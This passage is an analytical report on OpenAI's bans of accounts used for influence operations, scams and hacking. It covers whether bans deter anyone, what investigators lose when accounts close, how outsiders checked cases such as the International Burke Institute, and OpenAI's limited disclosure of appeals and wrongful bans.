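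That October OpenAI linked this operation to the actor behind "A2Z" and thanked Anthropic for publishing the details that made the connection possible. OpenAI did not publish its evidence for the link. If the link is right, the actor lost access to OpenAI's models in June 2024 and by the following spring was using a competitor's model for similar work, with AI making more of the decisions, before losing access to that model too.

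Other groups used several models without any known ban. "Stop News" combined ChatGPT with outside video tools. A Chinese-language phishing group used ChatGPT to research how it could automate more of its work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model, but OpenAI could not confirm that it did so. The "Cyber Special Operations" user claimed that teams in one province had tried the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on their own equipment. If groups like these lose ChatGPT, they may rely more on a tool they already know.

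OpenAI can enforce a ban because its ChatGPT models run on servers it controls, and every request passes through an account that it can monitor and close. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds, as files anyone can download. A group that runs the files on its own computers needs no account, and the developer never sees its prompts. The developer can forbid abuse in the licence or stop offering the download, but it cannot switch off copies people already have.

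This applies only to models that people run themselves. A group that uses DeepSeek through the company's own service still depends on a provider that could ban it.

Some Chinese influence operators still use ChatGPT despite the availability of open-weight models. Both campaigns in the June 2026 report used it to criticise American technology policy, even though the operators had to get around OpenAI's country restrictions and could presumably have used a Chinese model at home. OpenAI called this "ironic" and said it could not determine the reason. ChatGPT's better English or the operators' habit of using it could explain the choice. As long as some operators prefer ChatGPT to the alternatives, banning them takes away a tool they value.

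### Whether bans deter anyone

Bans deter misuse if people don't attempt it because they expect to lose access. OpenAI's case studies can hardly show this, because people who never tried leave no activity to report, but they do show people who kept trying.

A ban is a mild penalty compared with what a court could impose. Some workers at the scam centre in Myanmar asked ChatGPT about the criminal penalties for online scams, and a ban does not increase the risk of those penalties. Some workers in Poipet may not have been free to stop, and the threat of losing a chatbot account will not deter someone held in a compound. Users there kept records of employees' debts and disciplinary fines, and some conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts. OpenAI warned that people who carry out scams can themselves be victims.

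Organised groups can also plan for bans. The operators of "data center bandwagon" wrote a report on their Facebook work that treated losing accounts as a normal risk and called for backups.

The case for bans is stronger if their purpose is to make operations harder and more expensive to run. "A2Z" went quiet during three elections, when paid political comments are presumably worth the most. If it was a commercial service, as OpenAI suspected, it may have had to explain the silence to its clients.

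Losing their accounts probably hurt the hacking groups in the October 2025 report less. OpenAI found that its models had given them no new capabilities. The phishing group had mainly gained speed and more fluent language, which it could have got elsewhere with more effort.

OpenAI's investigations also give other companies leads. OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) reports that after OpenAI shared its findings, Meta confirmed that an Instagram account OpenAI had flagged was part of an Iranian operation. Meta has also helped OpenAI with "Stop News", and WhatsApp, which Meta owns, helped with Poipet. Such exchanges may well do more damage than the ban, because they can cause an operation to lose its audience. But OpenAI could share the same information without banning anyone, so these leads are a reason to investigate abuse and only indirectly a reason to close accounts.

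### What investigators lose

Investigators can learn a lot about an account's users while it stays open, and they lose that source when OpenAI bans it. In August 2026 OpenAI described Russian users who had used ChatGPT to write social media posts for the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. The posts led investigators to an elaborate website with a "sovereignty index" flattering to Russia. They checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere. OpenAI's models had written none of the articles, so without the posts the company might never have looked at the site.

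According to NPR, the internal reports of "Dark Clark" were even more revealing because they gave information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. In the Takaichi case, if OpenAI had banned the account at the moment of the refusal, it would have known only about a rejected plan. Because the account stayed open, investigators learned that the campaign had gone ahead and which hashtag to search for.

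The harm from delaying a ban depends on what the user is doing. The "Date Bait" scammers used ChatGPT to write to people they were trying to defraud, so the case for banning them quickly is strong, since every extra day could have meant another payment. An official who asks ChatGPT to polish a status report gets much less practical help and reveals much more, so a delay of a few weeks is easier to defend. The delay is still uncomfortable, because OpenAI's model was improving the prose of the "Cyber Special Operations" reports, which described the harassment of dissidents and their families.

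A ban can also push a group towards tools that no company monitors. OpenAI could describe the new methods of "Stop News" in detail because its operators had returned to ChatGPT. If they had moved all their work to a model on their own computers, investigators would have had little to study except the published videos and posts.

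## What outsiders have confirmed, corrected or disputed

People outside OpenAI nearly always work from published videos, posts and websites. They can check whether a post exists, when someone registered a domain, and whether an article first appeared elsewhere, but they cannot see the prompts, the location signals or the details that connect one ChatGPT account to another. So they can often confirm that a deceptive campaign existed, but usually have to trust OpenAI about which ChatGPT users were behind it.

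### Hacking groups that security firms already knew

Security companies see a different part of a hacking operation than OpenAI does, because they collect the emails and malware that reach its targets. OpenAI says two of the three hacking cases in its October 2025 report overlap with research by such companies.

The Chinese-language phishing group is the stronger match with outside research. OpenAI connected it to a group that the companies Proofpoint and Volexity call UNK_DROPPITCH and UTA0388, respectively. Its targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and think tanks, and ethnic and political groups critical of the Chinese Communist Party. One ChatGPT account shared an email address with the phishing messages, and details of the code the users were developing matched malware that both companies had described. Two such matches are unlikely to be chance. OpenAI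 wrote that the group had the "hallmarks" of work for Chinese intelligence, but did not name an agency.

The evidence on the Korean-speaking hackers is weaker. Their activity overlaps with a phishing campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions that the company Trellix reported. The campaign used XenoRAT, a program for controlling someone else's computer. The similarities OpenAI lists are the Korean language, activity that fits the time zones of China and Korea, and the subjects of the work. Many South Korean programmers would fit the first two. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had produced the malicious files Trellix described. It considered the overlap consistent with what security researchers know about North Korean hackers but declined to attribute the activity, which seems right on this evidence.

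OpenAI cites no outside research on the third group, the Russian-speaking malware developers. It linked them to criminal groups because they had posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel that it does not name.

These overlaps help establish who the hackers were and what they did elsewhere, but a researcher would need to read the conversations to test OpenAI's claim that its models gave the hackers no new capabilities.

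### The "Stop News" partnerships

Outsiders showed that OpenAI had overestimated one operation, "Stop News". OpenAI put it in Category 3 of the Breakout Scale when first describing it in 2024, largely because the operation seemed to have "information partnerships" with several UK-based websites. Real partnerships would have meant that other people had chosen to carry its content.

The French agency VIGINUM and researchers working from public sources later showed that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws in the other websites to add content without the administrators' knowledge. OpenAI cited this research in October 2025 when it lowered the rating to Category 2.

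OpenAI's mistake concerned public websites, where its access to the operators' prompts gave it no advantage over outsiders, who could correct the error themselves. OpenAI also deserves credit for publishing a correction that made one of its own cases look less important.

### The International Burke Institute

Outsiders checked the case of the International Burke Institute more than any other. OpenAI wrote about the institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel, on 25 August 2026. The institute's website claimed famous contributors such as Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama. OpenAI banned users in Russia who had generated posts promoting the institute, some of which appeared on accounts with its name and logo.

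Much of the evidence against the website was public. Of the 36 articles in OpenAI's sample, 34 were copied, and the site made errors that a real research institute would be unlikely to make. It credited an article on migration to Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food science, and used her photograph. An article on German politics mentioned "the Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages, and Germans call a coalition of the red, yellow and green parties a traffic-light coalition. OpenAI concluded that the article was probably machine-translated from a Slavic language.

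Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) checked the site independently for Fortune in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*. Two of its listed experts had died before the institute existed. Another, Susan Ariel Aaronson of George Washington University, said she had no association with it. After OpenAI published its findings, the site changed the credit on the migration article to one of the real authors. Fortune also searched the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and found nothing published on the site before October 2025. OpenAI's sample included articles dated from September 2025, so either the archive missed the earliest ones or the site backdated them.

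Jessica Brandt, a former US intelligence official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, found more false claims. She reports in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the site listed at least three current or former council experts, none of whom had heard of the institute. UNICEF denied being a partner.

Some coverage went beyond OpenAI's findings. Fortune reported that the site had credited all 34 articles to the wrong authors, while OpenAI said only that they were copied and that some had false credits. Aaronson, for example, had written the article credited to her. The summary above Brandt's article described an institute built with ChatGPT, "complete with papers", but OpenAI had said that its models wrote neither the articles nor the country reports.

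The institute rejected the accusation in a statement about coverage by the French newspaper Le Monde. The Jerusalem Post quoted the institute's claim that it publishes original research and keeps a library of other scholars' work "with full source attribution", which is hard to reconcile with the case of the food scientist. The institute also argued that other people's use of its publications does not prove cooperation or a common purpose. That is generally true, since no think tank controls who shares its articles, but it doesn't explain why accounts with the institute's name posted text that users in Russia had generated. The institute could reply that it did not run those accounts, and outsiders cannot check where the text came from.

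OpenAI wrote that a few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, and that it could not determine how these people, the institute and the operators in Russia were related. Public evidence strongly supports the charge that the website misused scholars' names and work. The link to Russia depends mostly on OpenAI's account data, with some support from the translated phrases.

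Meta could test that link better than a journalist could, because it can see data about the accounts on its own platforms. According to Brandt, Meta reviewed information from OpenAI and then disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram. Meta also reported that the operators had tried to place fabricated papers by invented authors on real academic sites. This added evidence that OpenAI did not have, although it was not an independent discovery because Meta started from OpenAI's lead.

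### OpenAI's stake in the data centre debate

OpenAI had no obvious commercial interest in a fake institute in Israel, but it had a large one in American technology policy, the target of two China-linked campaigns described in its June 2026 report.

The users behind the first, "data center bandwagon", asked ChatGPT for comic strips about capacity auctions, in which a grid operator pays power companies to be available in future. They based the strips on a real regional newspaper's reporting. Fake accounts on X then posted the material with links to genuine news stories about data centres and electricity demand. The accounts were deceptive about who was speaking, but the complaint about prices came from real reporting.

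The second campaign, "Tech and Tariffs", produced cartoons attacking US tariffs, with instructions to show President Trump and leave out Xi Jinping. One user called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with comments. The users' vocabulary suggested a link to China's police and security system, but OpenAI could not determine which organisation they worked for. OpenAI put "Tech and Tariffs" in Category 1, the lowest on the Breakout Scale, and found no sign that either campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts.

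OpenAI also described itself as a target. A group of X accounts claimed that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data. OpenAI's models had not written these posts, so the company relied on public behaviour to link the accounts to "Tech and Tariffs". For example, they reposted material from the "Tech and Tariffs" accounts, and accounts from both groups quoted the same unrelated tweet within a few hours. X appears to have independently suspended the accounts that quoted the tweet, which supports the view that they were fake but makes the pattern harder for others to check. OpenAI called the claims about its data "entirely false", but it was defending its own security, and the report contains no evidence for the denial.

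The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026) called the timing "convenient". OpenAI wants many more data centres, and it benefits if people see opposition to them as partly foreign. The article cites Data Center Watch's estimate that local opposition blocked or delayed projects worth more than $150 billion in 2025. OpenAI's report did little to answer this objection, since it called AI infrastructure "a foundation of US technological leadership".

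OpenAI did not claim that China had created the opposition to data centres. "The debate existed already," Nimmo said, and the report called it legitimate. OpenAI said it objected to the operators hiding who they were and why they were taking part. This fits its Usage Policies, whose rule against deceit would apply equally to fake Americans who praised data centres. OpenAI also published evidence that the campaigns had failed, which a company trying to exaggerate the threat might have left out.

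These points make it more likely that the campaigns were real, but they do not show whether OpenAI's interests affected which cases it published. Outsiders cannot see the cases OpenAI investigated but did not publish, so they cannot tell whether it would have given a whole report to two equally small campaigns on a subject less important to its business. OpenAI argued that the campaigns were significant because they showed Chinese operators testing messages opposing American AI infrastructure, and it compared them to earlier Chinese attacks on rare earth companies. The comparison is reasonable, but OpenAI's interests could have influenced its judgment of significance more easily than any other part of the report.

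Other people could also use the report to support claims it did not make. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation* predicted that politicians who favour data centres would use the report this way regardless of its findings. In E&E News's *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026) likewise expected it to fuel claims of foreign meddling. Within days, FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, had mentioned it alongside Senator Tom Cotton's request that the Justice Department investigate China-linked propagandists.

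Some of the political claims were about funding, and OpenAI's report has no evidence about that. *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers*, a WIRED article reposted on a University of Georgia site, describes a Bitcoin Policy Institute report that alleged foreign funding behind campaigns against data centres. House Republicans had cited that report in a letter. Independent researchers had seen little sign of a coordinated Chinese effort online. "We haven't found much," Darren Linvill of Clemson University said in Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026). His finding is compatible with OpenAI's, because researchers could easily miss two campaigns that almost nobody read.

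### Bans, appeals and mistakes

OpenAI publishes much less about its bans overall than about the cases it chooses to report. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives figures for government requests for user data and for child safety reports, including 126,597 child safety reports in the first half of 2026. The page gives no worldwide total for bans, appeals or reversed bans.

Anthropic does publish such totals. Its *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals from January to June 2026. About one appeal in ten succeeded, and the reversals amount to about 0.4% of the bans. Neither figure shows how often bans are mistaken, because some people with a good case never appeal, and many of the accounts may have belonged to spammers who opened new ones instead of appealing. The totals also do not separate organised abuse from other violations.

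OpenAI publishes figures on moderation and complaints in the EU, as the Digital Services Act requires, but they are a poor guide to the number of bans. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the company counts some warnings as suspensions and counts each action separately when it takes several over one piece of content. The figures cover users in the EU, while most of the operators in the disruption reports appeared to be elsewhere. The letter's list of covered services also omits the API, which the "A2Z" group used.

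According to OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024, trained staff typically review the individual violations that can lead to a ban, and a person reviews each appeal. The report gives no error rate for these decisions.

OpenAI has acknowledged wrongful suspensions, writing on its status page that "an issue caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended" and that it had restored access. Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a log from a monitoring service, dates the incident to 5 June 2026 and shows that it lasted under three hours. OpenAI did not say how many people the incident affected.

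A user who received a ban email that day asked for help on OpenAI's developer forum. In the thread, *Account Deactivated*, which rvarella started, OpenAI's support staff confirmed the fault and suggested a second appeal. They later wrote that the responsible team had reviewed the account and would not restore it, and that they could not say more about the decision. Neither the user nor readers of the thread could tell whether the ban was correct.

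OpenAI has also reportedly made at least one mistake in enforcing its rule against hacking. The Chinese technology site 机器之心, in *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026) ("Breaking: OpenAI begins mass account bans"), described a security researcher who lost an account for "Cyber Abuse" after reverse engineering, or taking software apart to learn how it works. OpenAI restored the account 11 days later, apologised, and said it had never prohibited reverse engineering. The article also collected complaints about a wave of bans on 8 November 2026. Many came from people who had shared accounts or resold access, but some people said they had done neither. The site did not verify these claims.

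None of these users was accused of belonging to a network in the disruption reports. OpenAI does not say in its reports of October 2025, June 2026 or August 2026 whether anyone it banned appealed. This omission matters most for the weakest cases, such as the user who wanted a daily digest of news about China, because an appeal could have produced an innocent explanation.

Brandt wants AI companies to publish threat reports routinely, as social media companies already do, so that researchers and journalists have regular leads. The Burke Institute case supports her argument, since most of the outside checks followed OpenAI's report. But more reports of the same kind would not give outsiders the prompts and account data.

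On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", which places it under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). Services in this tier must undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to some data. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (Pinsent Masons, *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*). It is not yet clear whether auditors or researchers will be able to see the evidence behind OpenAI's disruption reports.
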